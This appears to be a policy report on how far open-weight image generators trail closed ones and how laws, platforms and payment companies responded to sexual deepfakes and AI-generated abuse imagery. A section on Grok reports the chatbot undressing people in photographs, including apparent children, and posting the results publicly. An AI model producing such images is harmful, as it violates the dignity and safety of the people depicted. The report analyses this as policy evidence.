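In late September 2026, GPT Image 1, the version of GPT-4o's generator for programmers, had a rating of 1010. The best open-weight model on the list from before its launch, ByteDance's Infinity 8B, had 874. With a 136-point lead, GPT Image 1 would win about 69% of votes between the two. The ratings cover only generating pictures from a written prompt, not editing them.

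### The open-weight followers

| Model | Release | Rating (GPT Image 1 = 1010) | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image (Alibaba) | August 2025 | 888 | Apache 2.0 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 (Tencent) | September 2025 | 944 | Tencent's own |
| FLUX.2 [dev] (Black Forest Labs) | November 2025 | 1000 | Non-commercial |
| GLM-Image (Z.ai) | January 2026 | 889 | MIT |
| Ideogram 4.0, quality setting (Ideogram) | June 2026 | 1011 | Ideogram's own |
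| Qwen-Image-2.1 (Alibaba) | September 2026 | 1035 | Research licence |

Alibaba's Qwen team released the weights and technical report for Qwen-Image on 4 August (Qwen, 2025), 132 days after GPT-4o's generator came out. The model has 20 billion parameters. Willison (2025), in *Qwen-Image*, notes that the team used its own vision-language model to caption the training pictures, a method OpenAI had made popular with DALL-E 3.

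Qwen-Image had already caught up with GPT-4o on some automatic tests. It scored 88.3 on the detailed-prompt test, where Zeng and colleagues report 85.15 for GPT Image 1. But a VentureBeat reporter got repeated errors in the text and found the model no better than Midjourney at following prompts. The votes also favoured GPT Image 1, whose 122-point lead means it would beat Qwen-Image about 67% of the time. Developers can tune a model towards a known automatic test, and a test that checks whether the right objects appear doesn't measure how good the picture looks.

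The followers next caught up with GPT Image 1 in rendering legible text, which took them about nine months. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-Image rendered 95.2% of long English passages correctly, and Alibaba's December 2025 update of Qwen-Image rendered 95.6%. Zeng and colleagues report 95.6% for GPT Image 1 on a similar test. GLM-Image is otherwise unremarkable, with an overall rating one point above that of the first Qwen-Image.

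The gap in editing is harder to date. In October 2025 Shaun Pedicini compared seven models, including GPT Image 1, on twelve editing tasks. *GenAI Image Editing Showdown* (Willison, 2025) reports that only the open-weight Qwen-Image-Edit removed all the brown sweets from a glass bowl. One task out of twelve proves little, but it shows that an open-weight model could sometimes beat the closed ones within seven months. By 2026 several developers offered open-weight editors, and Tencent's ranked highest among them on Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard*.

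Qwen-Image-2.1 combines generation and editing in a single model with only 7 billion weights in its image-making part. It accepts up to ten reference pictures (TechNode, *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing*, 2026). It runs on an RTX 3090, a graphics card for home computers, and takes less than 30 seconds per picture (Martindale, *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*, 2026). Alibaba says the model beats Google's Nano Banana 2.0 in Alibaba's internal tests, but voters at Artificial Analysis put Nano Banana 2 ahead by 89 points.

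### What the followers' developers say about safeguards

Black Forest Labs gives the fullest account of its safeguards, which include filtered data, adjusted weights and a mandatory filter. Z.ai did not disclose GLM-Image's training data, so outsiders cannot check whether the company removed sexual pictures before training.

The licences do little to fill the gap. Apache 2.0 and MIT let anyone use, alter and redistribute a model, and neither restricts what people may depict. Alibaba stopped using Apache 2.0 with Qwen-Image-2.1, as the French site Developpez reported in *Alibaba Cloud lance Qwen-Image-2.1, un modèle IA de génération d'images*. The new licence probably does more to protect Alibaba's sales than the people in photographs.

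All the dates in this comparison refer to open-weight models, and the unrestricted copies may have appeared later.

### The gap by one rule

A simple way to date the gap is to count from a closed model's release to the first open-weight model with at least the same rating on the same list. The ratings from Artificial Analysis give these results:

| Closed model | Rating | First open-weight model to reach it | Gap |
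|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 (April 2022) | 542 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 (December 2022), 548 | 8 months |
| DALL-E 3 (September 2023) | 776 | Playground v2.5 (February 2024), 776 | 5 months |
| GPT-4o's generator (March 2025) | 1010 | Ideogram 4.0 (June 2026), 1011 | 15 months |
| Google's Nano Banana (August 2025) | 986 | FLUX.2 [dev] (November 2025), 1000 | 3 months |
| GPT Image 1.5 (December 2025) | 1105 | None by late September 2026 | Over 9 months |
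| GPT Image 2 (April 2026) | 1171 | None by late September 2026 | Over 5 months |

The 15-month figure for GPT-4o is fragile because a trivial difference in quality can add months to the gap when several models have nearly the same rating. FLUX.2 [dev] had come within 10 points after eight months, and a 10-point difference means losing 51 votes out of 100 instead of 50. GPT Image 1's rating is uncertain by 9 points either way. Nano Banana's rating is only 24 points lower than GPT Image 1's, yet its gap is a year shorter.

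Scores from a second voting site, Arena, give a much shorter gap of about six months. In mid-November 2026 it had GPT Image 1 at 1115 and Tencent's open-weight HunyuanImage 3.0 at 1151. The result doesn't come from a late revision of the scores, because an earlier edition of the same ranking, LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025), already had the Tencent model in fifth place on 3 December 2025. It was two points behind a closed Google model, and no OpenAI model was in the top nine.

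The two sites use different prompts and attract different voters. Scores also depend on who runs the model. Artificial Analysis lists HunyuanImage 3.0 twice, at 944 and, when it runs on Tencent's own cloud service, at 985. Arena has far more votes for this model, about 175,000 against 2,000, but more votes only reduce random error and don't show which site's prompts are the better test. The gap for GPT-4o is somewhere between 6 and 15 months, and the eight months to FLUX.2 [dev] are a reasonable single figure.

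### How far behind the best open-weight model is now

GPT-4o's generator is no longer the leading image generator. OpenAI released GPT Image 1.5 in December 2025, GPT Image 2 in April 2026, GPT Image 2.5 in September and Images 2.6 on 4 November.

In June 2026 a comparison site, in the AI bench's *Local image generation* (2026), gave GPT Image 2 a rating of 1338 and the best open-weight model, HiDream-O1-Image, 1184. For a difference of 154 points, the formula gives

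1 / (1 + 10^(−0.385)) = 1 / 1.412 ≈ 0.71

so GPT Image 2 would win about 71% of the votes. The figure was soon out of date. Artificial Analysis that month had a newer open-weight model, Nvidia's Cosmos3-Super, at 1230 in a version that works in several steps, against 1339 for GPT Image 2. That lead of 109 points corresponds to 65% of the votes.

By late September Artificial Analysis had reset its scale so that FLUX.2 [dev] scores 1000. The same two models were now 178 points apart, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 74%. Shifting every score by the same amount would not change the gap between two models, so the prompts, the voters or the way of running the models must have changed too. A government that quoted the June figure as "the gap" would have had to raise it by two thirds three months later, even if neither model had changed.

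| Date of the comparison | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Difference | Votes for the closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | GPT Image 1, 1010 | Infinity 8B, 874 | 136 | 69% |
| November 2025 | Nano Banana Pro, 1100 | FLUX.2 [dev], 1000 | 100 | 64% |
| September 2026 | GPT Image 2.5, 1195 | Qwen-Image-2.1, 1035 | 160 | 72% |

All the ratings in this table come from the September list, so they are on one scale. The open-weight models improved by 161 points in eighteen months but ended slightly further behind than they began. On Arena, the gap in November was larger, at 201 points, which corresponds to the higher-rated model winning 76% of the votes.

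Arena (2026) also gives a more favorable figure for open models, putting the best one in its art category, Qwen-Image-2.1, at "86% of the frontier score". This percentage is meaningless because the zero of an Elo scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would raise Qwen-Image-2.1 to about 92% with no change in the votes.

### Building a rival model and releasing it

A company that catches up with OpenAI doesn't have to publish its weights. ByteDance's closed model Seedream 4.0 has a rating of 1028 and came out in September 2025, six months after GPT-4o's generator. So ByteDance matched GPT Image 1 without the recipe within six months, and possibly sooner, since it was already building image generators before GPT-4o's appeared. During the other nine of the 15 months, companies with comparable models kept them closed or released weaker ones.

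Alibaba launched Qwen-Image-2.0 in February 2026 without the weights, and The Decoder reported that most users expected them to follow. In July it released Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro, also without weights, with a rating of 1088. The open-weight Qwen-Image-2.1 followed in September with a rating of 1035, so Alibaba evidently knew how to build a better model than the one it gave away. Black Forest Labs likewise sells access to FLUX.2 [max], rated 1021, and publishes FLUX.2 [dev]. In May 2026 the American company Krea introduced its Krea 2 models as a closed service, but Arena lists one version under a community licence and gives it the same rating as GPT Image 1.

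In 2022 Stability AI released the best model it had. In 2026 the gap depends on when a company decides that a model is no longer worth selling exclusively, and the company can change its mind quickly. If Alibaba had published Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro in July, the best open-weight model would immediately have been 77 points better. Planners should watch the closed models of companies that usually publish weights, since those show roughly what could become downloadable at short notice.

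### Why Epoch AI's estimates do not transfer to images

The research group Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The estimate uses an index that combines many ability tests, mostly of language models. The average gap on that index was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For computer-security tasks, the lag is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

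Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and finds when closed models first scored as high. The same method gives a longer lag when applied to image ratings. Qwen-Image-2.1, from September 2026, has 1035 points, and the first closed model above that was Google's Nano Banana Pro in November 2025, ten months earlier. Seedream 4.0 was 7 points short of Qwen-Image-2.1's score two months before that, so the lag could equally be a year.

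One reason for the difference is that the leading companies in language models and image generators are not the same. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's security index, but Z.ai's image generator is 146 points behind Qwen-Image-2.1. A company that is good at one kind of model is evidently not automatically good at the other, at least not without separate data and effort. The commercial reasons for publishing may also differ, and we can't predict from a four-month lag in language models when Alibaba will release its next image generator.

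The tests also measure different things. A security test checks whether a program exploits a flaw, while an image rating depends on taste. Epoch AI's closest test uses photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly, and open-weight models trail by about seven months on it, but it measures image understanding rather than image generation. None of these estimates accounts for safeguards.

### Did secrecy lengthen the gap?

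By the rating rule, the gap after DALL-E 2 was eight months, ending with Stable Diffusion 2.1. That is as long as the gap from GPT-4o's generator to FLUX.2 [dev], even though OpenAI had published most of DALL-E 2's research recipe. Stable Diffusion first came out 138 days after DALL-E 2, but that figure isn't comparable with these gaps because the two models were not equally good. Voters prefer DALL-E 2 to Stable Diffusion 1.5 by 87 rating points, or 62% of the votes.

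OpenAI also kept most of its recipe for DALL-E 3 secret, apart from the captioning method, yet an open-weight model matched DALL-E 3 in five months. If secrecy were the main obstacle, this should have taken longer than matching DALL-E 2.

Three or four cases are too few to show whether secrecy lengthens the gap, particularly when so much else changed. Far more companies were building image generators in 2025 than in 2022, which should have shortened the gap and may have hidden a few months of delay caused by secrecy. The best evidence for an effect is that no open-weight model on Artificial Analysis' list had matched GPT Image 1.5 after nine months. On Arena's November list, however, an OpenAI model that is probably GPT Image 1.5 scores 1236 and Qwen-Image-2.1 scores 1227, which is a tie given the margins of error.

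A full recipe would have helped a rival with the experiments, but it would not have provided OpenAI's user data or processors. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people make 4 billion pictures a week with its tools, and their corrections and repeated attempts could show the company where its models fail. OpenAI also has more processors than most rivals.

Rivals could use other published work to fill in some of what OpenAI withheld. Alibaba published a detailed report with Qwen-Image, and i1 and *LLaDA-Image* (2026) offer fully open recipes. Because there are many such sources, OpenAI's secrecy probably delayed followers by a few months at the very top of the rankings and by little or nothing below that.

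### Harms that need no better model

The people at greatest risk from image generators may gain nothing from a closed model staying 160 points ahead of the best open one. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a rating of 455, the lowest on Artificial Analysis' list, and would lose about 99 votes in 100 against GPT Image 2.5. But Thorn reported that altered versions of it were still offenders' most popular choice in 2024.

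The altered versions are better at their narrow purpose than the original's rating suggests, so general ratings are an even poorer guide to this kind of harm. The same is probably true of many sexual deepfakes, because a humiliating picture of a pupil only has to convince or amuse classmates on a phone screen.

Some harms need newer abilities. A forged letter or a faked screenshot of a conversation requires legible text, which the models of 2022 could not produce. Closed models led in this ability until some time between August 2025, when Qwen-Image came out, and January 2026. Another newer ability is editing from a single photograph, which spares the user the work of adapting a model to a face. For editing, the important date is when a capable open-weight model first ran on an ordinary home computer. Qwen-Image-2.1 could do so by September 2026, eighteen months after GPT-4o's generator came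 out, and smaller or compressed models may have done so earlier with poorer results.

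## How legislators, platforms and payment companies responded to sexual deepfakes

President Donald Trump signed the Take It Down Act, the first US federal law against publishing sexual deepfakes of adults, on 19 May 2025. That was 1,001 days after Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an unrestricted copy of DALL-E 2. The copy had come out 138 days after the original, so the law took about seven times as long.

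### What the harm figures count

Nobody seems to keep a reliable count of sexual deepfakes of adults. The best figures concern children, and most come from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of suspected child exploitation in the United States, and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain.

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. NCMEC has published two totals for 2025, one of more than 400,000 and another of 1.5 million. The larger one includes 1.1 million reports from Amazon that contained nothing investigators could act on. The rest divide as follows:

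| What the 2025 reports describe | Number |
|---|---|
| Users applying AI to an existing abuse file, without a text prompt | Over 145,000 |
| Users uploading a file and prompts to try to generate CSAM | Over 30,000 |
| Companies finding CSAM in training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | Over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | Over 3,000 |
| AI involved, but unclear how | Over 200,000 |

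Fewer than 2% of the 400,000 AI-related reports clearly concern someone who had made or kept AI-generated CSAM, and half don't describe what the AI did. The sixfold rise since 2024 therefore reflects both more abuse and more reporting by companies, and the totals don't show how much each contributed. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports of all kinds in 2025 (NCMEC, 2026).

NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025, while the companies that sent them in had labelled only about 11,000. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 children whom offenders directly victimised with such material in 2024 and 2025. In many cases the offender was someone in the child's life.

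IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives a lower figure of 4,586 because it counts only images, which made up about 1% of all the abuse images IWF recorded that year. YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) confirms that the other 3,443 files are videos. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the combined total grew by 14%, which implies a total of roughly 7,000 in 2024.

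| IWF count | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI-generated CSAM | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Images and videos together | About 7,040 (calculated) | 8,029 | +14% |
| Videos only | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |
| Images only | About 7,030 (calculated) | 4,586 | −35% |

The figures for reports come from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), and the figure of 13 videos comes from the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026). All four changes describe the same year, so a newspaper could truthfully report a record, a huge increase or a fall of a third, depending on which one it chose.

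The number of images the IWF found rose sharply again in 2026, to 6,310 in the first half of the year. That is 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*), though the IWF's figure for 2025 varies slightly between publications. Since 2025 was a low year for images, 2024 is the fairer comparison. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total will be about 80% above that of 2024. But these counts also depend on where analysts looked and how long they spent looking.

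Children's own reports give a closer view of what happens in schools. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* records 420 requests to a service called Report Remove in the first half of 2026 from British children who believed that someone had faked a sexual image of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of the images may have been made with ordinary editing software. The true number of victims is probably much higher, because a child has to know about the service and be willing to use it.

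For adults, the available figures mostly describe the supply of sexual deepfakes. Kamachee and colleagues cite the research company Graphika, which found that 34 providers of synthetic intimate imagery had over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. That figure doesn't count victims, and many visitors may have made no images. It does show that a large market existed thirteen months after Stable Diffusion's release and twenty months before Congress acted.

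### What the Take It Down Act bans

The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, whether the image is real or synthetic. It covers synthetic images, which it calls "digital forgeries", if a reasonable viewer could not tell them from real ones. If the victim is an adult, the maximum sentence is two years, and prosecutors must show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. Threatening to publish is also an offence. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, this criminal part took effect as soon as Trump signed the Act.

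The Act does not ban making a sexual deepfake or releasing a model that can produce one. An adult who generates a fake nude of a neighbour without showing it to anyone commits no offence under the Act. Other laws may apply, particularly if the picture shows a child.

The second part of the Act took effect on 19 May 2026. It applies to sites and apps that mainly host material from their users, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). These platforms must offer a way to request an image's removal. A valid request identifies the image, states that the person did not consent to its publication, and includes a signature and contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

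The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. A platform that ignored 100 valid requests would risk about $5.3 million in penalties, which could close a small site but would be a negligible expense for Meta.

Before the Act passed, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that 48 hours is too short to check a complaint. It expected platforms to delete whatever people complained about, including lawful pictures, and fairly criticized the Act for having no real penalty for false requests. The short deadline is easier to defend, because a platform can restore a lawful picture it deleted by mistake but can't make classmates forget a fake nude. Even 48 hours may be too long for a school, where everyone can see a picture in an afternoon.

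### Enforcement so far

The FTC opened a website for complaints on the day the platform duty began. It had already reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X, of their obligations. It then sent warning letters to 12 companies that sell "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude.

The letters accuse these companies of having no removal process, but not of breaking the Act by offering the tool, because the Act doesn't forbid that. A nudify company could therefore comply by adding a complaints form. The FTC was still asking the public for complaints in September (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026) and does not appear to have announced a fine or lawsuit under the Act by then.

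Criminal prosecutors have moved faster. In April 2026 James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child abuse. The Department of Justice believes this was the first conviction under the Act. Strahler had installed more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based AI models on his phone, so being blocked by any one of them would have made little difference.

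A court sentenced him to 15 years in September, 404 Media reported in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. Most of the sentence must rest on other offences, since publishing forgeries of adults carries at most two years under the Act. Court Watch, a newsletter about court records, lists two counts of cyberstalking besides the child-abuse charge. The Act let prosecutors also charge him for using faked images against the adult women.

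By July there was a "flurry" of federal cases, according to Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026). The outlet, which is hostile to the Trump administration, relays a report that some of them raise serious questions.

Authorities have also seized websites. Federal officials took over several domains in June (TechSpot, 2026, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*). In September the Manhattan district attorney seized 12 sites with sexual images of about 1,200 people (Cole, 2026, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*). In October the FBI and French police seized two more sites and arrested a 25-year-old suspected administrator (Johnson, 2026, *FBI, French authorities seize deepfake CSAM-for-sale websites*).

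Seizing a site can help a hundred victims at once if their pictures are all on it, but it doesn't help a pupil whose picture is circulating in a group chat.

### Where the 45 months went

Senators introduced the bill in June 2024. The Senate passed it that December, but the session ended before the House voted, so its sponsors had to reintroduce it. The Senate passed it again by unanimous consent in February 2025, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April.

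| Event | Date | Days since Stable Diffusion | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senators introduce the bill | 18 June 2024 | 666 | 22 |
| Trump signs it, and the criminal ban begins | 19 May 2025 | 1,001 | 33 |
| Platform duties begin | 19 May 2026 | 1,366 | 45 |
| First sentence under the Act | 8 September 2026 | 1,478 | 49 |

Only two votes were cast against the bill, so disagreement can hardly explain the delay. Almost half of the 45 months passed before anyone introduced it. The legislative process then took eleven months, including the false start, and Congress gave the platforms a grace period of another twelve.

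August 2022 is a sensible date from which to measure the response, because a capable general image generator became available then without effective safeguards. The date is open to dispute, however. Kamachee and colleagues trace a notable rise in nudification tools to 2017, which would mean Congress took more than seven years to act. Victims also had some legal protection before 2025. IAPP notes that almost every state has criminal rules on deepfakes, though these rules differ.

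### British and European rules on the tools

Britain already treated a realistic AI-generated image of child sexual abuse as if it were a photograph, so making one was a crime. In February 2025, about 29 months after Stable Diffusion's release, the government announced a further offence of possessing, making or distributing an AI model designed to generate CSAM, punishable by up to five years in prison.

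The offence has since become law, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 (2026)*, from the news site bdnews24. By the time of that October 2026 report, nearly 50 months had passed.

This offence applies earlier than the Take It Down Act, because police who find a model fine-tuned on abuse images can act before a picture appears online. But it covers only tools made or adapted to produce such images. Although the first Stable Diffusion could produce them after some alteration, its developers had designed it for general use, so the offence would fall on the person who altered it.

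In November 2025 the British government also proposed letting authorised developers and child-protection organisations test directly whether a model can generate CSAM, which Creţu and colleagues could not lawfully do. Testers could examine any open-weight model, even if its developer refused to help, because they can download it themselves.

The IWF welcomes the plan but complains that no law requires companies to run such tests before release or share the results. Without that duty, probably only careful developers will run the tests. It is also unclear whether anyone has yet received permission to test.

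According to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a website on technology compliance, the European Union's 2026 amendments to the AI Act ban nudification apps, reportedly starting in December 2026. If that date holds, the ban begins about 51 months after Stable Diffusion's release and has not yet been tested in practice. The website is repeating a reported date, which is weak evidence, so anyone who needs to comply should check the final text.

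A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes, but gives them until June 2027, almost five years after Stable Diffusion's release. AI-generated CSAM is legal in some member states, according to the IWF. A revised directive on child sexual abuse would change that and also ban instructions for making the material, but the IWF described it as not yet passed in its review of 2025. In October 2026 the IWF was again urging the EU to act.

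A ban on nudification apps can put pressure on companies that need customers, advertisers or a place in an app store, but it will have much less effect on someone running an altered model on a home computer.

### Civitai and the payment companies

Most people who misuse an open-weight model download a version that somebody else has altered, or use an app built on one. In 2025 the IWF found subscription services that offered ready-made models of particular children, some of them known abuse victims. Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers and the sites that host altered models are the bottlenecks in this supply chain, because there are far fewer of them than there are users.

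Civitai is the most prominent of the sites that host modified versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. By its own figures, people used it to train 446,000 adapters in 2024. Adapters are small add-on files that teach an image generator something new, such as a drawing style or a person's face. Civitai banned sexual images of real people but for years allowed adapters for generating images of them, so the ban depended on users not combining those adapters with a model that generates sexual images on their own computers.

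In the spring of 2025, payment companies pressed Civitai over its sexual content. Civitai tightened its rules, but its card processor dropped it in May anyway. Civitai then banned all AI models of real people and told its users that the payment partners it hoped to work with next required the ban.

In July 2025, 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, a much larger platform. Kamachee and colleagues describe a separate website that archives Civitai's models and pictures so that people can get around Civitai's moderation.

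Earlier in 2025, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell of the University of Oxford had counted nearly 35,000 publicly available models of identifiable people, with almost 15 million downloads. The re-uploaded files would be about a seventh of that number of models, although the two counts may not cover the same ones. Someone looking for a particular actress had to search harder than before the ban, which might discourage a casual user but would not stop a collector.

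Adapters are difficult for Hugging Face to moderate because nobody can tell whom one depicts by reading its weights. If the uploader leaves out the name, a moderator has little to search for. Model-sharing sites could exchange fingerprints of the files they ban, as child-protection organisations do with abuse images. That would catch exact copies, but an uploader could evade it by changing the file slightly.

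The ban also matters less as editing models replace adapters, because editing a single photograph creates no model of the victim for Civitai to remove.

Payment companies have power here because a website can hardly sell subscriptions without them, and they can act without going to court. But they were as slow as legislators, since Civitai's ban also came after 33 months, in the same month as the Take It Down Act. They are a poor substitute for legislators because nobody elected them and a site they drop has little chance to appeal. In July 2025, under similar pressure, the game stores Steam and itch.io removed or hid many adult games, including lawful ones that depicted no real people.

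### A few models account for most sexual video

The same pattern is now developing in video. In October 2025 Kamachee and colleagues found ten families of open-weight video generators with more than 10,000 monthly downloads. They counted how often each family appeared on Civitai and the archive site, separating sexual from harmless material.

| Video model | Share of harmless altered models | Share of sexual altered models |
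|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 41% | 62% |
| HunyuanVideo (Tencent) | 24% | 16% |
| Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | 9% | 8% |
| LTX-Video | 3% | 6% |
| Mochi 1 | 14% | 1% |

Wan was even more dominant among finished videos on Civitai, where it produced 94% of the sexual ones. It also produced 91% of the harmless videos, so most of that figure reflects its general popularity. People often altered Mochi 1, but seldom for sexual purposes. The reason is unclear from the counts. The model may be worse at drawing bodies, or its users may have different interests.

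Because of this concentration, a decision by Alibaba about training data could affect most sexual use of open-weight video models, at least until people switched to another model. It also makes moderation easier, since a site that checks new versions of Wan and HunyuanVideo covers more than three quarters of the sexual models in this sample. But the figures are a year old, and the popularity of video models changes quickly.

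### Grok and the failure of a closed model

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok is built into X, and a new editing feature let anyone alter a picture that someone else had posted. Grok edited photographs to show women and children in bikinis or transparent clothing, and posted many of the results as public replies, where the people pictured could see them.

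The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 pictures that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate includes pictures of people in swimwear, and the group could not tell which pictures showed a real person who had not consented, so it is not a count of NCII. It is also not comparable with the IWF's figures, which include only criminal images.

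Users didn't need a leaked model, a training recipe or a graphics card to make these deepfakes. xAI had kept the model's weights private, but its safeguards were too weak. For the people in the photographs, the result was at least as bad as if someone had used an open-weight model, and the images appeared in public replies, where others could see them immediately.

Governments responded within weeks:

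| Response | Date in 2026 | Days since 29 December |
|---|---|---|
| xAI limits the feature on X to paying users | 9 January | 11 |
| Indonesia blocks Grok | 10 January | 12 |
| The British regulator Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X | 12 January | 14 |
| X announces a block on such edits of real people for all users | 14 January | 16 |
| The European Commission opens formal proceedings | 26 January | 28 |
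| A British ban on creating intimate deepfakes of adults takes effect | 6 February | 39 |

Opening an investigation is much easier than passing a law, so the 14 days and 33 months are not directly comparable. Ofcom and the Commission could also use laws on online platforms that were not yet usable in August 2022. Ministers were able to bring the British offence of creating sexual deepfakes into force within weeks of the pictures appearing because Parliament had already passed it in June 2025.

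The other reason for the speed is that xAI ran the service. Regulators could locate the company, it wanted to stay in those markets, and it could change what Grok did for every user at once. Stability AI had no such control over Stable Diffusion after 22 August 2022. A closed model can do harm as quickly as an open-weight one, or faster, but its developer can still intervene when forced to.

Some legislators have since tried to ban the technology itself. Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns both Grok's conduct and the nudification apps, but considers the law far too broad and "pretty clearly unconstitutional". Depending on its wording, a ban on technology that can undress people in pictures may also cover general image editors. Congress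 avoided much of this difficulty by punishing publication, but this left the tools legal.

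## Planning around an expected gap

Training a program to recognise what a picture shows with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses this example to explain how new abilities spread from a few rich developers to many other people. If governments and schools can roughly predict that spread, they can prepare for an unrestricted copy before it appears, whereas Congress started on the Take It Down Act after such copies had appeared.

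### Why the leading developers see a new ability first

Pilz and colleagues split the falling cost into two parts. Hardware prices determine how many operations an investment of i dollars buys, written f_h(i). Training methods determine how much performance p those operations produce:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The amount of computing a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better methods halved the computing needed for image recognition about every nine months. At those rates, over four years, cheaper hardware would cut the cost by a factor of 4 and better methods by a factor of about 40. A $1,000 cost would fall to about $6, close to the price in 2021.

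This has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can afford it. The *performance effect* is that the same money buys a better model, so the leaders move ahead too. Suppose a large company, a small firm and an individual keep their budgets constant. The large company reaches a new ability first, then the small firm, then the individual, and by then the company has a better model. Dangerous abilities therefore tend to appear first at a few large companies. Pilz and colleagues call the time before malicious or careless people get these abilities the "critical period", and want governments to use it.

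The model needs two adjustments for image generators. First, as Pilz and colleagues acknowledge, a developer who publishes weights gives everyone the ability at once. Nobody had to wait until individuals could afford to train Stable Diffusion.

The other is what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling, the point where a better model is no longer more useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress hardly mattered. Sexual deepfakes seem to have a similar ceiling, since offenders in 2024 were still content with altered versions of a 2022 model. Pilz and colleagues hope that leading developers can use their better models for defence, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do, but a better image generator can't protect a pupil from deepfakes made with a worse one.

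### Adapting to an ability that has spread

Data filtering and closed access limit what models can do or who can use them. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) expect such measures to become less practical as more developers can train capable models. They want governments to add *societal adaptation*, or reducing the harm from an AI ability while assuming it will spread. They compare this to climate policy, where countries cut emissions but also prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

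They describe harm as a chain of five steps: someone develops an ability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Adaptation acts on the last three. Their examples are election manipulation, cyberattacks and loss of control to AI decision-makers, but the chain also fits a sexual deepfake at a school. The use is making the picture, the initial harm is that classmates see it, and the further damage may be months of bullying or blackmail.

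- Avoidance makes the use harder or riskier. A criminal offence belongs here, because the threat of punishment works before the act.
- Defence tries to prevent the initial harm after someone has made the picture, for example by blocking it when a pupil tries to upload it.
- Remedy limits the damage after people have seen the picture, through removal, counselling and help from the school.

Bernardi and colleagues want societies to repeat a cycle of forecasting the risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they work. They define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. Registering large training runs, one of the early warnings they suggest, would miss most image generators, as the European Union's compute thresholds do. Pre-release tests and incident reports would be more useful.

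### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called the available time an "adaptation buffer". She was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which proposed keeping dangerous models from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards.

Toner accepts that these measures may have a place, but thinks trying to block access indefinitely would fail and damage freedom. She argues that a government can watch the huge computing clusters that the most advanced models always need, but a fixed ability gets cheaper to build every year, so controlling it means watching ever more people. She compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until anyone with enough land is a suspect because ordinary soil contains traces of it. Knight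 First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that even nuclear controls, which could rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium, took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

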